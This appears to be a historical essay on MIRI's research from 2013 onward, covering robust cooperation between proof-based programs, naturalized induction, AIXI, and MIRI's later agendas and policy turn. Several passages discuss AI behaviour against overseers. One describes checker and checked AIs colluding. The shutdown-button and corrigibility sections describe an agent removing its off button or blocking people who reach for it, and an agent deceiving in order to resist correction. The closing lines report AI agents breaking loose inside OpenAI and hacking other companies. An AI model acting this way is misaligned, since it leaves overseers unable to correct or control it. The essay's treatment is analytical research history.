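The original FairBot can search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that versions that only search for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists how high the limit must be as an open problem. He also describes an alternative that needs no proofs, in which a program simulates its opponent and responds to the result. The program must occasionally act without simulating anything, so that two such programs simulating each other eventually stop.

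*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) gave machine-checked proofs for programs with limited searches. It also showed how a limited FairBot plays against its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot cannot be exploited, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. The same swap shows that two CupodBots defect against each other when two FairBots would cooperate, even though CupodBot looks more trusting.

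MIRI had hoped for cooperation, but Duclaux and colleagues were worried about it because some safety methods use one AI to check another, and these fail if the two collude. In the team's prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more. Developers who want an honest checker may therefore have to limit what it knows about the system it checks.

Language models let researchers test programs that nobody designed by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first asked models to read 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. This task is easier than predicting a program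 that itself reads code, because the partner never changes its behavior.

They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that took the opponent's code as input, and let the agents revise the programs over ten rounds of play. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a coin-collecting game on a grid, agents that simply maximized their own score displaced both.

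The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat works only when the players meet repeatedly, while FairBot was meant for a single meeting. None of the programs had to prove anything, either. The experiment is good evidence that models can understand strategic code, but little evidence about whether they would cooperate in MIRI's way. Another extension, *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), replaces readable programs with lists of adjustable numbers, which are closer to what a trained neural network contains.

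### Naturalized induction and a cheaper way to write

The tiling agents paper had taken about two months of researchers' time, so MIRI tried a less time-consuming method for the next problem. Yudkowsky posted a rough explanation in a Facebook group and answered questions there for several hours. Rob Bensinger planned a series of posts based on this material and drafted them. Several people, including Yudkowsky, commented on the drafts, and Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, coordinated the project. The first post appeared on Less Wrong in December 2013, and *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger 2020) later collected all five posts.

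Readers found the first post unusually clear, and the method saved Yudkowsky's time. But it produced essays and no theorem like the one about FairBot, and the problem remained what MIRI called a philosophy problem.

Naturalized induction, which Muehlhauser called "non-Cartesian" induction in his 2012 list, is induction by a reasoner that treats itself as part of the physical world it models. Bensinger began with an imaginary reasoner called Cai, which sees four colored patches at a time. Cai has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta, and has to predict the next four patches.

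Cai assumes that it is the middle tile in a three-by-three grid of black, white and gray tiles, which change according to fixed rules. The four patches come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. At least two hypotheses then fit everything Cai has seen:

- **Hypothesis A:** cyan always means black, yellow means white and magenta means gray. The northern patch was cyan once, in the third group, so the northern tile must have turned black and then white again. This takes complicated rules. Neighboring gray and white tiles usually swap, but a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third.
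- **Hypothesis B:** the colors mean the same, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan. The northern tile only turned gray, and one rule is enough: neighboring gray and white tiles swap.

A and B make different predictions about what Cai will see later. Each combines a theory of the grid with a bridge hypothesis, which links the physical world to the reasoner's data. A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler physics, so Cai needs a way to weigh the two kinds of simplicity against each other. If Cai penalizes complicated bridges too little, it could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some elaborate experience. If the penalty is too large, it could decide that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations.

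Bensinger argued that programmers cannot safely avoid the problem by building in one fixed bridge, because they cannot be certain enough of physics or of how the AI's data arise from its hardware. A self-improving AI would also keep changing that hardware.

### Why AIXI leaves itself out

Solomonoff induction has no separate place for a bridge hypothesis, because each of its programs outputs the reasoner's data. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses this kind of prediction to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running his mind.

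Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI can consider only worlds that a program could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so none of these worlds contains it. A version with limited computing power could run on a computer, but Bensinger argued that even this version cannot represent its own destruction. Its hypotheses all predict the next item in an endless stream of data, so none can predict that the stream will end. Such an agent might drop an anvil on its own computer, expecting to lose only some of its usual input.

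In a comment on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), the second post in the series, V_V objected that computable versions of AIXI could easily represent themselves as part of their environment, and could treat "this destroys me" as "this puts the world in a state where I can never earn reward again". Bensinger accepted that an agent could evaluate such scenarios, and said that if a crude fix made the flaws harmless, there would be no need to abandon Solomonoff induction. But he doubted that one fix would be enough, because an agent needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions of its own thinking, not only what would kill it.

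V_V answered that people start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and brain injuries affect the mind. This shows that a reasoner can start with a wrong view and correct it, as long as it can consider the right one. The dispute was over whether AIXI's hypotheses allow that. Yudkowsky added that the question matters most for self-modification, since an AI that rewrites itself depends on its model of how it works.

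### Embedded agency

In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant renamed this family of problems in a series of posts that became *Embedded Agency* (2019). An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world, and made of the same material. They asked how such an agent should make decisions, how it can model a world too large for it to represent in full, how it can build successors it can trust, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. The first three questions roughly match Altair's problem, naturalized induction and tiling agents.

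MIRI researchers had already found a partial answer for AIXI in 2015. They imagined a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. An AIXI that uses the oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, and point out that an algorithm can approximate the oracle ever more closely. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

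Wyeth and Hutter also tested the more obvious remedy of letting AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else. People had generally assumed that this fails, but nobody seems to have analyzed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail even in a world that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. Their proof relies on a specially chosen sequence of actions that no computer could generate, and the agent might never act that way. A small correction to the probabilities removes the failure in every deterministic world. The case against this remedy is therefore weaker than the posts of 2013 and 2014 suggested.

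Hutter also co-wrote a much larger attempt, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which came mostly from Google. Its agents consider whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. With a reflective oracle, the true universe is always among their hypotheses, so they eventually predict accurately even when other agents are predicting them.

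This work brings the three problems together. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, so the agents give them more weight and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without reading each other's code and without anyone placing a logical node by hand. But they reason as EDT agents do, and Altair had faulted EDT because agents that follow it give up cats.

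## Why the series stopped and what replaced it

MIRI published five write-ups, though Muehlhauser counted four because he classed the intelligence explosion paper as strategy research. Only two of the five came from his 2012 list, and nobody wrote up the list's other three topics.

In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky's research program broke down into "dozens" of sub-problems. Yudkowsky's four write-ups covered at most a sixth of them, if "dozens" means at least 24. He had a queue of other problems to write up, and in October 2013 he told MIRI's critics that his next job was to describe a number of them as fast as possible, perhaps on Facebook first.

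MIRI does not seem to have announced the end of the series. Muehlhauser recorded several difficulties in 2013 but did not say that they had ended it. It is fairly safe to infer that they did, because by mid-2014 he was planning a different kind of document.

### What a write-up cost

The tiling agents paper alone took as much researcher time as Muehlhauser had budgeted in 2012 for Yudkowsky's share of the whole project, partly because the research kept advancing while the paper was being written. Yudkowsky brought a draft to the April 2013 workshop, then rewrote much of it because participants made progress there, including Benya Fallenstein's work on parametric polymorphism.

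MIRI wanted its researchers to spend their time on research, but it had few other people who could explain the problems well. Muehlhauser hoped to hire more such writers in 2014. The leading researchers MIRI wanted to work with commonly told him that the work was not formal enough, or that understanding it would take more effort than they were willing to spend.

These difficulties made each other worse. Only someone who understands a problem deeply can make it formal, and in 2013 that usually meant Yudkowsky. The essays on naturalized induction took less of his time but were unlikely to satisfy anyone who wanted more mathematics. A series that impressed mathematicians would probably have taken more of his time.

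MIRI also explained the problems through tutorials and talks. Every workshop began with a day or two of tutorials, which introduced about 35 researchers to problems they had not known well. Yudkowsky presented tiling agents and robust cooperation in a talk at MIT in October. Tutorials and talks need less polish than a paper, but they reach only the people who attend, and nobody recorded the MIT talk.

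### The shutdown button

Yudkowsky disagreed with Amodei and Steinhardt about how much of this work was necessary. According to MIRI's published summary of their October conversation, Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to make a problem precise enough to be 50% or 80% solved before outsiders could take it up. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a plain English description was enough, because academics know how to formalize a problem once they understand it.

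Steinhardt seems less certain in Open Philanthropy's transcript. He expected Yudkowsky's approach to attract more people because they could get a paper out of it with almost no work. Yudkowsky estimated that stating the Löbian obstacle had been about half the work of solving it.

Steinhardt was much more excited by a different problem, in which an AI with unlimited computing power has to learn an unknown utility function. Yudkowsky had an outline full of similar problems but thought none was as crisp as the Löbian obstacle. This is probably much of why the topics about human values never became write-ups.

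Yudkowsky then gave an example of an open problem: design a self-modifying agent that keeps its shutdown button through every rewrite. Steinhardt liked it, but said he would be surprised if known techniques did not already solve it. He suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if the input is 1.

Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine the AI runs on, and that an AI with a goal would build itself a new machine without that property. If the AI wants to stack red blocks as high as possible, for example, a shutdown would leave it with a lower stack, so it has a reason to get rid of the button.

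Steinhardt tried again with an agent that maximizes utility while always keeping a working button. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an agent could keep the button and still block anyone who reached for it, and Steinhardt agreed that it would. He now understood what Yudkowsky wanted, but did not think it was the right problem to work on yet, because researchers would first need to know how an AI can reason sensibly about an environment it is part of, which is close to naturalized induction.

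The exchange partly supports both sides. A computer science graduate student heard the problem in English and twice solved a different one, much as Yudkowsky would have expected. But one conversation was enough to correct him. A short text that addressed those two misunderstandings in advance might have done the same for other readers, even with the problem far from half solved.

### Steinhardt's advice

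In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that MIRI's culture and way of communicating were perhaps bigger obstacles than researchers' lack of background knowledge. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, he recommended starting from the harm that badly engineered systems do and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones, which can worry people who don't believe in superintelligence. He also thought MIRI should point to a specific "next core difficulty" and, if possible, a way to measure progress on it, because people tend to work on what they can evaluate. His own candidate was turning properties that people intuitively want from a system into formal requirements.

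Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked the idea because they expected it to attract work of almost no value. He was more open to it, but still thought researchers contributed most when they asked how an AI would use a result.

Steinhardt also said that much of Yudkowsky's writing was not clear or concise. Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky had a different idea of clarity, and wanted readers of his posts on quantum mechanics to feel the many-worlds interpretation "in their bones". Steinhardt thought this was good for winning converts but badly suited to skeptical academics. However, he doubted that decision theory was relevant to AI safety at all, and clearer writing would not have changed that.

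### Who came

Thirty-five researchers took part in MIRI's five workshops in 2013. Fifteen had PhDs, but only three were professors, and almost all were under 30. From June to the end of the year, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend future workshops. It had so far judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those came to a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

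MIRI expected to hire two of the participants. Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined in 2014, and four more researchers followed in 2015, according to MIRI (2016). Soares had to study several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses before he could take part in a workshop.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the write-ups, because people applied to attend workshops and learned about the problems in tutorials there. A published problem should be most useful to researchers who work on it elsewhere, but Muehlhauser said that although many new people had seen the research program, it had led to less independent work than he had hoped.

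### One agenda instead of a series

In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI drew a similar lesson from the workshops. Newcomers found it difficult to contribute without better tutorials and more time to think, so MIRI planned to invite mostly experienced people to its research workshops. It also planned to put recruiting ahead of building a wider field when the two conflicted.

AI researchers had also begun to ask what the technical agenda was and what they and their students could do about it. The same question had embarrassed Muehlhauser in 2012. He now planned to answer it with a single overview, supported by tutorials in many cities.

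Soares and Fallenstein published the overview, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in December 2014. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They chose problems that mattered for alignment in particular, that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, and that people could not safely leave for AI systems to solve. They left out program verification, a field close to Steinhardt's interests, mainly because many researchers already worked on it.

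The agenda has six topics, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists a supporting paper for each. All four of the problems on Muehlhauser's count are there in some form:

| Problem | On the 2012 list | Write-up begun in 2013 | Topic in the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics of self-improvement | Yes | Yes | None |
| Naturalized induction | Yes | Yes | Realistic world-models |
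| Second-order Solomonoff induction | Yes | No | None |
| Utility functions from human decisions | Yes | No | Value specification |
| Value extrapolation | Yes | No | Value specification |
| Decision theory | No | Yes | Decision theory |
| Robust cooperation | No | Yes | Decision theory |
| Tiling agents | No | Yes | Vingean reflection |
| Probabilities for unproved mathematics | No | No | Logical uncertainty |
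| Shutdown button | No | No | Error tolerance |

"Vingean reflection" is reasoning about agents too clever for the reasoner to predict in detail. Soares and Fallenstein named it after the writer Vernor Vinge. Human values also returned to the agenda, although Soares and Fallenstein called the question of how to act under moral uncertainty a "philosophical problem" and the others "technical".

They stated most of the problems as a question or two in English. Their problem about naturalized induction, for instance, was what set of environments could contain the agent and how to score its predictions. Many of the problems were far from half solved. This was closer to what Amodei had asked for than to Yudkowsky's rule, and probably helps explain how they covered so much in one document.

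### Corrigibility

The shutdown button also became part of a larger topic, corrigibility. Soares and Fallenstein called an agent's reasoning "corrigible" if the agent treats itself as incomplete and possibly dangerously flawed, and so lets people correct it. As a small test case, they asked for preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press.

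To see why this is difficult, suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10. If it values being off at 0, it will try to stop people from pressing its off button, and if it values being off at 12, it will press the button itself. If it values both at exactly 10, it has no reason to do either. This is roughly the idea behind "utility indifference", a technique from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working, or to put one in any new agent it builds. Soares and Fallenstein considered Armstrong's technique only a partial solution.

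They were also skeptical of simply penalizing deception and manipulation, because the agent would still want to resist correction and would look for ways to do so that the programmers' definitions didn't cover. They wanted a kind of reasoning in which the incentive to deceive never arises.

### The machine-learning agenda

In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, for systems built with machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, covers value specification and error tolerance, and leaves the general theory of reliable agents to the 2014 agenda. MIRI retitled the 2014 agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish the two.

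One of the eight topics in the new agenda starts from a well-known parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does very well, but only because it has learned to recognize the weather: all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for clarification. Another topic, "mild optimization", aims to get a system to stop once it has achieved its goal well enough.

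Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and others had meanwhile written a separate agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", on practical problems in existing kinds of machine learning. Taylor and colleagues found a fair amount of overlap with their own list, which they described as broader and less well explored.

In October 2016 MIRI was dividing its research time between its two agendas, and explaining them still took a lot of time. Soares, who by then ran MIRI, said in its online question session that MIRI had probably spent too much time that year writing up results and proposals. He also thought he had wasted a lot of time by overestimating how many concepts he shared with Open Philanthropy, a major funder.

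### Open Philanthropy's doubts

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed the theoretical part of the 2014 agenda, the part that had grown out of the write-ups. He estimated about a 20% chance that this work would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they developed it fully and did little other alignment research. He lowered the estimate to about 10% after allowing for other approaches.

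Dewey knew of no case of anyone using a complete theoretical description of an agent, such as AIXI, to design a real AI system or fix its problems. Training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of also seemed more promising to him. Finally, few AI researchers were enthusiastic about MIRI's theory. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed some of the papers for Open Philanthropy, and their reviews were thoughtful but mostly unfavorable. Dewey concluded that poor communication could explain only some of the lack of interest.

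His own example partly counts against this. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers championed it, which he blamed on communication and social dynamics. He believed AI researchers were different because the ones he trusted most had looked closely at the work and were still unconvinced.

Soares replied that MIRI expected a better basic understanding of AI systems to help with many kinds of failure, much as probability theory helps people who work on machine learning. It did not choose each problem to prevent one particular disaster. He added that small early mistakes can be hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, where a decision made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text still causes security holes.

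Dewey has so far been closer to right about what AI would look like. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on human writing and feedback, not systems derived from a theory of rational agents. This does not show that developers can make them safe without such a theory, which was Soares's main concern. Dewey himself wanted the work to continue at about its existing scale, partly because few other people would do it.

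### Secrecy, then politics

By then MIRI had started a new line of research that involved much more engineering. From 2018 it kept its results private by default because it feared speeding up progress toward superintelligence, a risk Muehlhauser had warned about in 2011 and 2012. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Little of the work had been published, so it was hard for outsiders to judge why.

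A reader also repeated the old complaint about secrecy in the discussion under MIRI (2025), calling it a poor strategy to withhold most of the work while raising money from the public. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee defending the organization during its fundraiser, answered that people made too much of the secrecy, and that MIRI wanted the freedom to try long shots without justifying each one. He acknowledged that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though he thought it had been the right bet. He called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

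Early in 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected. At least one colleague disagreed, arguing in the announcement that MIRI's greater strength was still research.

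This largely reversed MIRI's 2013 move from outreach to mathematics. A reader commenting on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wondered how much influence MIRI might have had if it had never sold the Singularity Summit. The agent foundations researchers seem to have been forming a separate group by then, since another comment wished "the new Agent Foundations team" and MIRI well separately.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, last updated December 2025) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes MIRI's preferred remedy, an "Off Switch" consisting of the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development worldwide. It is very different from the button Yudkowsky discussed with Steinhardt. MIRI hopes the Off Switch will lead to an internationally coordinated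 halt.

MIRI's research has changed to match. In August and September 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* covered ways to verify how others use computing power, and the future of legal thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. In October, MIRI updated a memo of statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures that is meant to show that China is willing to discuss global rules for AI.

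Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in a bestselling book in September 2025. A year later, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the events since then in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They described how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and started hacking other companies in July.
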